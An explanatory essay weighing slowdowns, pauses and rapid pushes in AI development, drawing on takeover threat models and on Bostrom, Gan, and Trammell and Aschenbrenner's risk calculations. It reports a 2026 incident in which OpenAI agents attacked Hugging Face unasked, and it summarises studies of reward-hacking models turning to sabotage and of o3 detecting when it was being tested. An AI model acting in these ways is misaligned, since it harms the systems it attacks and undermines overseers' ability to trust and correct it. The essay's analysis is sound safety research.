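# Slowing AI development or pushing quickly past a threshold: which is safer, and when

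## The choice, the terms and the positions

Companies in the United States and China are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that equals or surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. Many researchers, and some leaders of those companies, fear that such systems could escape human control. There are two opposing proposals for reducing that danger. One is to slow development, so that safety researchers and public institutions have more time to prepare. The other is to move quickly to AI systems that can do safety research themselves, and to use them to help with the more dangerous systems that follow.

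Supporters of both proposals want as much good safety work as possible to happen before dangerous systems exist. They disagree about when that work is most productive.

### The terms

*Alignment* means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and also the research on how to do it. Hobbhahn and Räuker, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, use the word more broadly to mean agreement with the goals of humanity. The narrower meaning suits a discussion of timing better, because an AI system can do exactly what its developer wants and still serve a bad end, and another year of engineering does little to prevent that.

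*AGI* (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, and *superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds them. The step from one to the other might be short. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) assume for the sake of analysis, without arguing for it, that early versions of superintelligence quickly build better ones. *Catastrophe* here means AI-caused human extinction or irreversible loss of human control.

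Two levels of capability matter most for timing. The *threshold* is the level at which AI systems can do much of the work of alignment research themselves. *Takeover capability* is the level at which a misaligned system could take irreversible control from humans. A misaligned system without takeover capability can still do harm, from nuisances to crimes. In July 2026, for example, a swarm of agents from the AI company OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The economic damage was minimal. But Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an equally misaligned swarm with greater capabilities could have done catastrophic damage.

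Much depends on whether AI reaches the threshold or takeover capability first. If it reaches the threshold first, developers will for a while have able research assistants that could not seize control even if they tried, and people can check their work and discard whatever looks wrong. If takeover capability comes first, or the two arrive together, developers cannot get that help without building something that could already overpower them. They would have to trust it before it has helped them find out whether it deserves trust. In that case people must do the essential work earlier, with weaker tools, and a pause is most useful.

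Neither level has a sharp boundary. An AI system might run experiments well but interpret the results badly. Whether a system could take over depends on its skill, how many copies are running, what access they have, and the world's defences. A system that is good at alignment research is also probably good at AI research in general, so its arrival may speed up other AI research and shorten the useful interval.

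### Five paths

The threshold is the point at which AI systems can do much of the alignment research. The baseline is the *present pace*, at which developers go as fast as money, chips and competition allow, including any speedup from AI systems that help build their successors. In a *uniform slowdown*, every stage takes longer. In an *early pause*, developers stop advancing the frontier (the most capable systems) for a time, well short of the threshold. In a *pause at the threshold*, they continue until they reach it, then hold capabilities there for a while. In a *rapid push*, they deliberately reach the threshold sooner than they otherwise would.

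Some invented numbers make the differences easier to see. They assume that the threshold comes first.

| Path | Years until the threshold | Years from the threshold to takeover capability |
|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 3 | 1 |
| Uniform slowdown, to half speed | 6 | 2 |
| Early pause of one year | 4 | 1 |
| Pause of one year at the threshold | 3 | 2 |
| Rapid push | 2 | 1 |

Both one-year pauses delay takeover capability to year five. People do the extra year of research more or less alone in the early pause, and with help from AI systems in the pause at the threshold. The slowdown adds both kinds of research time and is by far the longest.

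The rapid push looks poor in this table because it loses a year of human research and adds nothing in the last column. It therefore needs some further justification as a safety measure. It might keep a careful developer ahead of a careless one, or it might make room for a pause. If a push saves one year and is followed by a one-year pause at the threshold, takeover capability arrives in year four, as it would at the present pace, but two of those four years fall after the threshold instead of one.

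In practice, the two columns would be less separate. Chips could keep accumulating in data centres during an early pause, and a developer who then used them all at once might get through the second interval in much less than a year. Rivals who ignored the pause would continue on their own schedules.

A fair comparison also has to follow each path until it ends in either a catastrophe or a world that has superintelligence safely under control. If the comparison stopped at a fixed date, say 2035, every delay would look good simply because it would push some of the danger past that date.

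### Safety and overall value

People often confuse the question of which path gives the lowest chance of catastrophe with the question of which path is best once the benefits of AI are also counted. The answers can differ widely.

If only the first question mattered, and nobody could cheat, a permanent halt would be best, because AI that nobody builds cannot take over. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a halt is also dangerous. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, many of which superintelligence might cure, and humanity faces other existential risks too. He compares the decision with risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest calculation, superintelligence raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, so launching it immediately increases the life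 expectancy of people alive today as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

Bostrom does not call a 90% chance of extinction safe. He gives that figure in answer to the second question, and from what he terms a person-affecting perspective, in which only the interests of people who already exist count. On an impersonal view, which also counts all the generations that might come later, extinction is a vastly larger loss and a delay of some decades matters comparatively little. Citing his own 2003 paper, Bostrom says that even very long delays can be best on that view if they lower existential risk. He can therefore recommend haste or patience depending on the perspective, without changing his mind about the technology.

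In 2018, Bostrom and colleagues had already split the hope for superintelligence along these lines. One aim is for life originating on Earth to eventually reach its full potential, and another is for this to happen soon enough that people now living can enjoy some of it. They write that how much weight each aim deserves depends on one's values. The chance of catastrophe on each path does not depend on values in that way, and any judgment of overall value must take it into account, so it makes sense to estimate that chance first and consider the benefits afterwards.

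### The main positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want the longest delay. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they propose a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, because they regard misaligned superintelligence as almost certain doom. Their proposed treaty has no end date, but Bostrom thinks they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, which would make their proposal an extremely long early pause.

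The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants to slow the last and most dangerous stage of AI development. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts, in which the American and Chinese governments act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. One member, quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), spoke of spreading development over "maybe a decade or so" where it might otherwise take a single year. Even with this slowdown, economic growth in the scenario stays extraordinarily fast throughout, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary.

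By December the group was asking for more. Eli Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thought the United States should resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

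Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a halt or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He prefers speed limits, such as a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a significantly stronger model to improve its successors. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, even with AI systems speeding up the research. Much of their disagreement is about how much time is needed. America's lead over China might be long enough for a delay of a year or two, but not for the many years Lifland thinks are necessary, which is why he puts so much weight on an international deal.

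For people who share his focus on those now alive, Bostrom advises going fast and then pausing briefly, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have the actual system and can use its abilities. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, and he does not claim that his analysis supports any particular policy.

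Some people who take the danger seriously oppose any pause; the AI researcher Nora Belrose is a well-known example. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) collects many of the arguments on this side, although Katja Grace herself leans towards slowing down. Fast work on capabilities might make progress smoother, with fewer sudden jumps. Safety work might be of little use until just before dangerous systems arrive. A slowdown might also bind mainly careful developers and the countries that listen to them, and so let reckless developers take the lead. The second argument applies to *early* pauses. It fits well with a pause at the threshold, and Grace's list includes the idea of getting as close to dangerous AI as possible and then stopping.

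Others think the risk is small. If they are right, delay would postpone many benefits while removing little danger. When *AI 2040* appeared, Semafor reported criticism from "accelerationists" who reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. But someone who puts the chance at one in ten also rejects that idea, and may still think the risk justifies years of delay. Hobbhahn and Räuker grant a more careful version of the view, that acceleration is good if one is confident that the answers to alignment already exist or will come in time. They add that few people in their own community, effective altruism, have that confidence.

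### From "pause" to "pacing"

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument that such a system might destroy humanity to a wide audience. For years afterwards, the people who took the argument seriously mostly tried to solve alignment and did not try to change the speed of development. Grace complained in December 2022 that people worried about extinction from AI had long dismissed or ignored proposals to actively slow its development.

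The proposal became front-page news in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. Amodei and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, did not. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who study the ethics of AI, objected that the letter focused on hypothetical future threats and overlooked the misuse of AI already under way.

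The signatories were asking for an early pause, and Amodei still thinks it made little sense at the time, because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so researchers could have done little with the extra months. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says current models are different, and his essay of September 2026 made "pacing" the common word for a slowdown short of a halt. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. Governments were less supportive. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times saw pacing as an attempt to hold China back.

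### How near the threshold is

Pausing at the threshold was hypothetical while AI could not do research. Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. These are a company's estimates about its own staff and products. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. The central ideas behind its recent models still came mostly from people.

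An outside test supports the same conclusion. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. The test was hard and covered only one technique, but together the two results suggest that AI systems already do a good part of the labour of AI research and supply little of its originality. Anyone who intends to pause at the threshold therefore has to decide fairly soon what would count as reaching it.

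## How speed changes the total risk

### State risk and step risk

Someone who lives in a house with faulty wiring runs a small risk of fire every night, so living there for ten years is roughly ten times as dangerous as living there for one. Replacing the wiring is also dangerous, because the electrician could get a shock or leave a bad connection behind a wall, but that risk is about the same whether the owner calls the electrician this year or in ten years.

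Bostrom drew this distinction for humanity as a whole in *Superintelligence*. A *state risk*, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, grows with the time spent in some condition. A *step risk* comes from making a transition, however long the transition takes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of the first superintelligence as a step risk. The total risk jumps when the system appears and then probably stops growing, because either a catastrophe has happened or the superintelligence can prevent later ones.

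If that is right, delay alone does not reduce the danger from AI, and it leaves humanity exposed to other dangers for longer. Delay helps only if people use the time to make the transition to advanced AI safer. Bostrom still leaned towards patience in his book. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading group on the book, he thought the danger of remaining in a world without advanced AI was low compared with the danger of the transition, and this was a big reason he did not welcome fast progress in computer hardware. If he was right, a long period of preparation would add little risk compared with the danger it could reduce.

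Developers release one AI model after another, and people use each for months. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, therefore counts both state risk and step risk throughout development. A model in use poses a state risk, since the longer people use it, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, is a step risk.

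### Adding up the danger

Both kinds can go into one sum. The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over time gives the cumulative hazard, so 1% a month for a year gives 0.12. The probability of catastrophe over that year is slightly lower, about 11%, because a catastrophe can only happen once. In general, a cumulative hazard of H means a probability of 1 − e^(−H).

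Leaving safety research aside for the moment, the cumulative hazard of taking AI from one level of capability to a much higher one is:

> H = (hazard per month at each level × months spent at that level, added over all levels) + (hazard of each step, added over all steps)

In this identity, speed changes only the number of months, so slowing down increases the state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged. Suppose that at full speed each contributes 0.3, for a total of 0.6 and a 45% chance of catastrophe. At half speed the state risk doubles, which raises the total to 0.9 and the chance to 59%. The slowdown is then safer only if something that happens in the extra time removes more than a third of that 0.9. Safety research is the obvious candidate, but better laws or stronger defences would count too.

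The total risk also depends on how capable the model is during the extra months. A year spent with a model that can barely carry out a plan adds almost no risk, while a year spent with one on the verge of takeover capability could add more than all the steps combined. The half-speed path in the example does badly partly because it spends longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones.

### How long to wait for a safer launch

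Damon Binder published a very simple model of this trade-off in 2021, which Gan cites as a source for the more detailed model below. In Binder's model, a superintelligent system is ready, and the only decision is when to launch it. The launch causes a catastrophe with probability p. If it goes well, the system protects humanity from all other existential dangers from then on. Until the launch, those other dangers (nuclear war, engineered pandemics and so on) pose a background hazard of b a year, while safety research lowers p at a rate r.

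Waiting a little longer lowers the launch risk by r × p per year. It costs b × (1 − p) per year, which is the chance that some other disaster destroys a world in which the launch would have gone well. As p falls, the gain from waiting shrinks and the cost grows. The best moment comes when the two are equal:

> r × p = b × (1 − p), and therefore p = b / (b + r)

If p is already below that value, waiting increases the total risk. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, how long to wait depends heavily on the background hazard.

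| Background hazard per year | Best wait | Launch risk by then | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 98 years | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 30 years | 1% | 4% |
| 1% | 8 years | 9% | 16% |
| 5% | none | 20% | 20% |

The top row shows a world where only natural disasters threaten humanity. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites one in 870,000 a year as an upper limit for that risk. For all human-made dangers today, it uses the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of about 0.1% a year. At that rate, a 30-year wait reduces the total risk from 20% to 4%. But if the true background hazard is 1% a year, the same wait raises the total to 27%, and launching on the first day would have been safer.

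The model's main weakness, when applied to AI, is that it assumes the finished system goes unused during the wait and the rest of the world stays the same. Strong models would remain in use and rivals would keep developing their own, and both raise b. A 5% yearly chance that somebody reckless launches a doomed system first would put humanity in the bottom row. The steady 10% a year is also only an assumption. Research might go much faster once there is a system to study, or stall for lack of good ideas.

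### What a month of pause is worth

Gan replaces the single launch with a *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. In the scenario, the takeoff starts when an AI can do all of software engineering and ends when one dominates the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control.

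Gan takes both figures from the AI Futures Project and says they are judgments, not estimates. Gan also mentions much lower figures from others. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and in surveys the median AI researcher answered between 5% and 10%.

A 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Gan splits this hazard evenly between state and step risk and places three-quarters of it in the last three months. The hazard rate starts at about 0.5% a month. If it stayed at its final level, the probability of a catastrophe within a month would be about 70%.

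Safety research builds up knowledge, and this knowledge scales down the hazard of every later model by the same proportion. Suppose a developer stops for a month to do safety research and then carries on exactly as planned. There is no step risk during that month, because nobody is training a stronger model. The current model is still in use, though, and it has some hazard, w. The month's research removes a fraction m of all the hazard still ahead, A. The pause therefore saves m × A and costs w, and it lowers the total risk only if

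> m × A > w

At the start of the scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235. A month of pause reduces the hazard by 0.119 and adds about 0.002, so the reduction is about fifty times the increase. Near the end, the model in use is itself dangerous and there is little hazard left to reduce. After month 15.9, a pause with the usual amount of safety research does more harm than good.

In this calculation, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The year of research multiplies all later hazard by 0.356, which reduces it from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting with the initial model adds 0.018, so the total hazard is 0.511, which corresponds to the 40% chance.

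The 40% is an input to Gan's calculation, taken from the AI Futures Project, which had judged that the risk would fall to about that level if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan represents that policy as a 12-month pause and then chooses the safety productivity (how much a month of research reduces the hazard of later systems) that produces 40%. The useful result is that a benefit this large requires every month of research to remove 8.3% of the danger of all later models. If research is half as productive, the same calculation gives a risk of 57%. Nobody has measured safety productivity in these units, and it could be lower still if what researchers learn from the first model does not carry over to the stronger ones.

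The condition for a useful pause does not depend on the 75% figure, because someone who thinks AI is much safer will shrink both w and A by the same factor. If the full-speed risk were 10%, the same pause would reduce it to about 4%. An optimist and a pessimist can therefore agree that a pause lowers the risk but disagree about whether the reduction is worth a year's delay.

How the danger is spread over time matters more. Because Gan's initial model is so harmless, research at the start of takeoff only has to remove about 0.17% of the later hazard per month for a pause to be worthwhile. If the same total hazard were spread evenly over the 18 months, research would have to remove about 2.8% per month, about sixteen times as much. Someone who thinks the first AI able to automate software engineering is already quite dangerous should therefore be less willing to pause at that stage.

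### If safety research achieves nothing

One proposal for slowing AI would reserve minimum shares of a developer's computing power for customers and for safety research. In Gan's version, the share left for making AI more capable falls from 50% to 7.7%, and takeoff lasts 30 months instead of 18. If the safety research achieves nothing, this limit raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer still takes all the same steps and spends longer with each model.

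Another proposal is to make developers use older models for their AI research. With useless safety research that is considerably worse, at 16.8 points, because it adds most of its delay late in takeoff, when each month is most dangerous. A 12-month pause at the very start would add less than one point if development then resumed exactly where it had stopped. (Computing power that piles up during the pause would change this.)

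These losses are modest next to the possible gains. Gan also tries ten versions of the model with different assumptions about how safety research works and how long the danger lasts. In those, minimum shares for customers and safety lower the probability of catastrophe by between 15 and 71 percentage points. Suppose research is either useless, so that the limit raises the probability by 5.4 points, or good enough for the limit to lower it by 15, the smallest of those gains. One would then have to be nearly three-quarters sure that research was useless before the limit raised the expected risk. This crude calculation leaves out rivals, as Gan's model does apart from a fixed allowance for delay. A rival who overtakes a careful developer could turn a modest loss into a large one.

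### The argument that faster progress is safer

Spending less time at each level reduces state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this to argue for faster technological progress in general. They are concerned with existential catastrophe from any human technology, including AI.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, the hazard rate depends only on the current level of technology, so there are no step risks. Faster progress brings dangerous technologies forward, but it also brings forward whatever comes after them. Hurrying therefore shortens the dangerous period if technology eventually becomes safe, and if it never does, a catastrophe will eventually happen at any speed. Stopping permanently is the worst choice in this model, because any constant hazard eventually leads to catastrophe. They consider a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might be lower that year than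 it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if such shocks kept happening, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

They also give a reason to expect that technology will become safe. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a sensible government spends a growing share of income on safety. The hazard rate first rises and then falls. They call this the "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists have proposed for pollution.

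In the model, jumping ahead in technology slightly improves humanity's chance of survival. For example, if the hazard today is 0.1% a year and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely, jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. That rate can still be well below the present one, so their conclusion does not imply that slowing down usually makes things worse or that moving forward is the only way to reduce the damage, as a business commentary, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), infers. The commentary itself quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner as saying that faster growth increases the risk from transitions if the danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experimentation.

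### Does the argument apply to misaligned AI?

The basic model leaves out step risk, the risk that comes from the transition itself, which may well be most of the danger from misaligned AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner seem to agree. In their slides for a 2025 conference, they list building an AI with "unknown but immediate impact" as an example of step risk. They show that speed has no direct effect on this risk if each step is equally dangerous at any pace. If steps are more dangerous when they come close together, faster progress raises the total risk.

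For AI, the most likely case seems to be that taking steps closer together makes each one riskier. A developer who trains three generations of models in a year has less time to examine each one, and may start on the next before finding out what was wrong with the last. Gan assumes that the risk of each step does not depend on speed. If it does rise with speed, Gan's figures understate how much a slowdown can reduce the total risk.

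The argument also requires progress to be *balanced*, with protective measures speeding up as much as everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own counterexample. Suppose that protection improves with time alone, however fast technology grows, so that after nine years any given technology is a hundred times less dangerous than at the start. If technology grows slowly enough, the cumulative hazard stays finite and humanity may survive. Fast enough growth outpaces the protection, which makes the cumulative hazard infinite and survival impossible.

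People fear a takeoff in AI research, which would not speed up legislatures, treaty negotiations or human researchers. Alignment research would keep pace only if AI systems did a great deal of it, and did it well. The plan to move quickly to the threshold depends on the hope that they will, so anyone who uses the argument from economic growth to support that plan is assuming the point in dispute.

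The Kuznets curve is even less help. It depends on governments responding to greater wealth with something close to the best safety policy, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn the result. They note that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley consider actual policy on existential risk far from optimal. Even a good government would struggle in Gan's scenario, where most of the danger arrives within three months, which leaves people little time to become richer and more cautious.

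A high peak of danger is, on its own, a reason to get past it quickly. Hurrying becomes a mistake when people could have used the time beforehand to lower the peak, or when the speed itself raises it. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier article by Aschenbrenner, suggests that hurrying stops making sense if the peak is high enough. Height alone doesn't support that conclusion, but the objection probably feels right because both of the other conditions are plausible for AI.

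The case against stopping forever still holds. At a background hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity would face a nearly 10% chance of dying from something else during a century-long halt, and a higher chance during a longer one. Over a decade, the chance is only about 1%. In Binder's model, with the same background hazard and a launch risk of 20%, a ten-year delay offsets the risk it adds if research during that time lowers the launch risk to 19.2%.

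## What extra time before the threshold buys

Binder's model sets a low bar for a useful delay, but a delay in which nobody learned anything would still fail to clear it. The case for slowing down now, while the ideas in alignment research still come mostly from people, has four premises:

- Alignment is unsolved.
- Progress on it takes calendar time, which money and staff cannot fully replace.
- People would use the extra time to work on it.
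- What they learned would still hold for later, more capable systems.

Few people now dispute that alignment is unsolved, though the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did not settle how serious the problem is. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026), a forum post written after the attack, reports that Altman called it the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally". It also quotes a milder reading, which compares the agents to a recovering drinker locked in a liquor store. On this view, the security test that set off the attack exposed them to a temptation they normally avoid, so their behaviour reveals little about their goals. Even if that is right, OpenAI did not intend the attack, and a training method that fails when agents are tempted does not solve alignment.

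### Serial and parallel research

Some research is *parallel*, meaning that it goes faster with more people. If a team has to read 10,000 transcripts of an AI system's behaviour, ten times as many readers will finish in about a tenth of the time. In *serial* research, each step depends on the result of the previous one, so adding people doesn't speed it up much.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied this distinction to AI in a 2022 post, *A note about differential technological development*. He thought alignment needs more serial work than building powerful AI does. If so, a discovery that speeds up both fields equally still does harm, because it leaves alignment researchers less calendar time, and hiring more of them cannot make up for the loss.

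Suppose a method for detecting deception in AI systems takes four rounds of experiments to develop. Each round lasts nine months, because researchers have to train a model and learn where and why it fails before they know what to try next. After the fourth round, the method still needs 240 person-months of routine testing, which any number of people can share.

| Researchers | Months to finish |
|---|---|
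| 10 | 60 |
| 20 | 48 |
| 100 | 38.4 |
| 1,000 | 36.2 |

If takeover capability arrives in month 30, the project fails no matter how many people work on it, but if a slowdown delays that capability until month 42, forty researchers are enough for the project to succeed.

Real projects are less rigid. A large field can try several ideas at once, so it may need only three rounds, and faster chips shorten each round. Nobody has measured how much of alignment research has to be done in sequence. Soares expects it to need deep ideas that build on one another, and adding researchers speeds up that kind of work least. Someone who expects ordinary engineering, with a lot of testing and patching, should expect hiring to help more.

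### Who would do the work

Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928. Grace points out that nobody seriously tried to turn the discovery into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Those eleven years produced little progress because hardly anyone was working on the problem.

Alignment is better staffed than that, but the field is small. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on governance and other non-technical work. Developers seldom publish how much of their computing power they use for safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on aligning superintelligence, and Fortune reported a year later that the team had never received it.

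These figures are a stronger reason to hire than to delay. Doubling the field would add as much parallel work in a year as a one-year pause would, without holding up development. Delay adds something hiring cannot when the work has to be done in sequence, or when recruits need years to become useful.

A slowdown might also free people and chips for safety work. Grace counts moving effort from dangerous research to safer research as one way of slowing down, and notes that a year's delay gives humanity eight billion extra person-years, of which only a tiny part has to be useful. But a participant in the forum discussion *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, who is involved in gene editing, worries about getting a pause when nobody has a plan for the time. The extra effort could also go into the wrong plan. A participant quoted in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* considers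 deference and harmlessness bad targets for training, and thinks more "alignment" work of that sort could make outcomes worse.

### Belrose's objection

Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, doubts that even a large and well-organised field would gain much from a pause. Nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so engineers build something, fix its faults and test it again. She argues that a pause breaks this feedback loop because researchers can then test their ideas only on models no stronger than the ones they already have. When she wrote, that meant GPT-4, which she thought people could already align pretty well.

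Belrose also thinks that alignment and capability are almost inseparable. One of her examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a developer trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. RLHF turned hard-to-control language models into helpful assistants, so it counts as progress on both. If most advances are like this, a ban on capability research would also stop much of the alignment research it was meant to allow time for.

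As evidence, she cites the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, which she treats as a kind of pause because alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. They theorised, argued about philosophy and ran some toy experiments, but in her judgment they achieved very little. MIRI has since admitted that its efforts failed, and many now regard the computer scientist Stuart Russell's "assistance game" programme, begun in 2016, as mostly irrelevant to modern systems. She expects another such "winter" during a pause, with plausible but false ideas becoming orthodoxy because no experiment refutes them.

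The comparison is weak because the field before 2020 was tiny and had no capable models, whereas researchers in a pause today would keep every model that exists. *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's overview of the 2023 debate for which Belrose wrote her essay, reports at least some agreement that a successful pause would ban new frontier models and leave smaller ones available. Belrose's reasons for optimism about alignment also support her opponents here. She stresses that researchers can read and alter every number inside a neural network, which they cannot do with a brain. If so, a frozen model is unusually well suited to study.

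Holden Karnofsky (2023), in *We're not ready*, thought researchers could already learn a huge amount from that year's models. He would favour a worldwide pause if everyone shared his views, despite a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, who is Anthropic's president. Development would restart once it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and pause again before the risk became more than negligible. He thought this series of small steps and stops could plausibly take decades. It would keep Belrose's feedback loop running, but more slowly.

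That design also addresses Belrose's greatest concern, which is sudden jumps in capability. She thinks almost all the danger of catastrophic misalignment comes from these jumps, because they leave no time to notice and correct faults. She expects a pause to cause such a jump when it ends, because better hardware will have accumulated. Small steps would make one less likely, if governments could keep to them.

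The remaining part of her objection gets stronger as the pause gets longer, because researchers presumably learn more in their first year with a new model than in their fifth. Newer models also give them more to study, which is partly why Amodei favours slowing down now but did not in 2023.

### What carried over to newer models

Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Learning to cheat led to worse behaviour, including sabotage. RLHF with ordinary chat conversations, a method that had worked well for chatbots, made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. Researchers could not have observed this in a model that only chats, which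 gives some support to Belrose's view.

The same study also tested a simple remedy called *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that exercise. The model still learns to cheat, but the cheating leads to much less misbehaviour of other kinds. Anthropic said that it had begun using this finding from a deliberately flawed research model to train its commercial Claude models.

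It is also becoming harder to tell whether a safety method still works on newer models. In September 2025, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published tests of a technique, first used on an earlier generation of OpenAI's models, that trains models to reason about written safety rules before they act. Further training of this kind cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may explain some of the improvement. Ten months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack does not show which method failed, or whether this one was to blame, but it is a reason not to assume that the 0.4% rate holds outside tests.

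In Gan's calculation, safety knowledge never loses its value, but these cases suggest that some of it does. Techniques fitted to one way of using AI probably become outdated fastest, while an understanding of why training produces bad behaviour should stay useful longer. Early research is therefore more valuable when it tries to explain bad behaviour than when it fixes the current model's faults.

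### Preparation outside the laboratory

Some preparations, such as security, depend much less on having capable models and are slow for reasons that no discovery will remove. Karnofsky thought that adequate protection against theft could take years to build. If someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and they spread, the developer cannot take them back, and later techniques may make the model more dangerous than it was when stolen. He therefore thought that training even slightly larger models added to the risk.

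Developers also need better tests. Karnofsky's sequence of steps and stops works only if someone can detect dangerous capabilities early enough to stop again. Researchers can develop some of these tests on current models, but they can only confirm that a test gives warning in time by using it on the next model.

Governments need time to pass laws and reach agreements. Grace observes that geopolitics changes fairly often, so each year brings another chance of a deal with a government that now refuses one. Public opinion can change even faster, as it did in February 2020 as Covid spread. A campaign that wins one year of delay might use that year to persuade enough people to win several more.

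Change can also be for the worse, as when a government that favours restraint loses an election. Whether to welcome a few years of random events therefore depends on how bad the present course looks. Someone who expects catastrophe should welcome almost any disturbance, while someone who thinks today's leading developers are unusually careful has more reason to fear one.

### A halt of decades

Yudkowsky and Soares think that giving today's researchers a few more years is nowhere near enough. In *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* (2023), Yudkowsky dismissed the proposed six-month moratorium and called for an indefinite, worldwide one. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the difficulty lies partly in the researchers. Alignment does not look fundamentally unsolvable to them, but they think people are not yet intelligent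 enough for their belief in a solution to be good evidence that it works.

They draw a comparison with the alchemists, who were consistently fooled about turning lead into gold. Science normally survives such mistakes because later results correct them, often repeatedly. They argue that a mistake with superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from it. They also don't want to rely on AI systems to find the answer, because they expect any system clever enough to find it to be dangerous already.

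They would therefore use a halt partly to make people more intelligent. Researchers somewhat more intelligent than Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they are rationalising and stop expecting ideas to work when they won't. Einstein arrived at general relativity from slight evidence, decades before satellite clocks confirmed it, and they take this as a sign that people can sometimes get hard things right without a long series of failures. The example is awkward because Einstein also spent much of his later life on a unified field theory that never worked.

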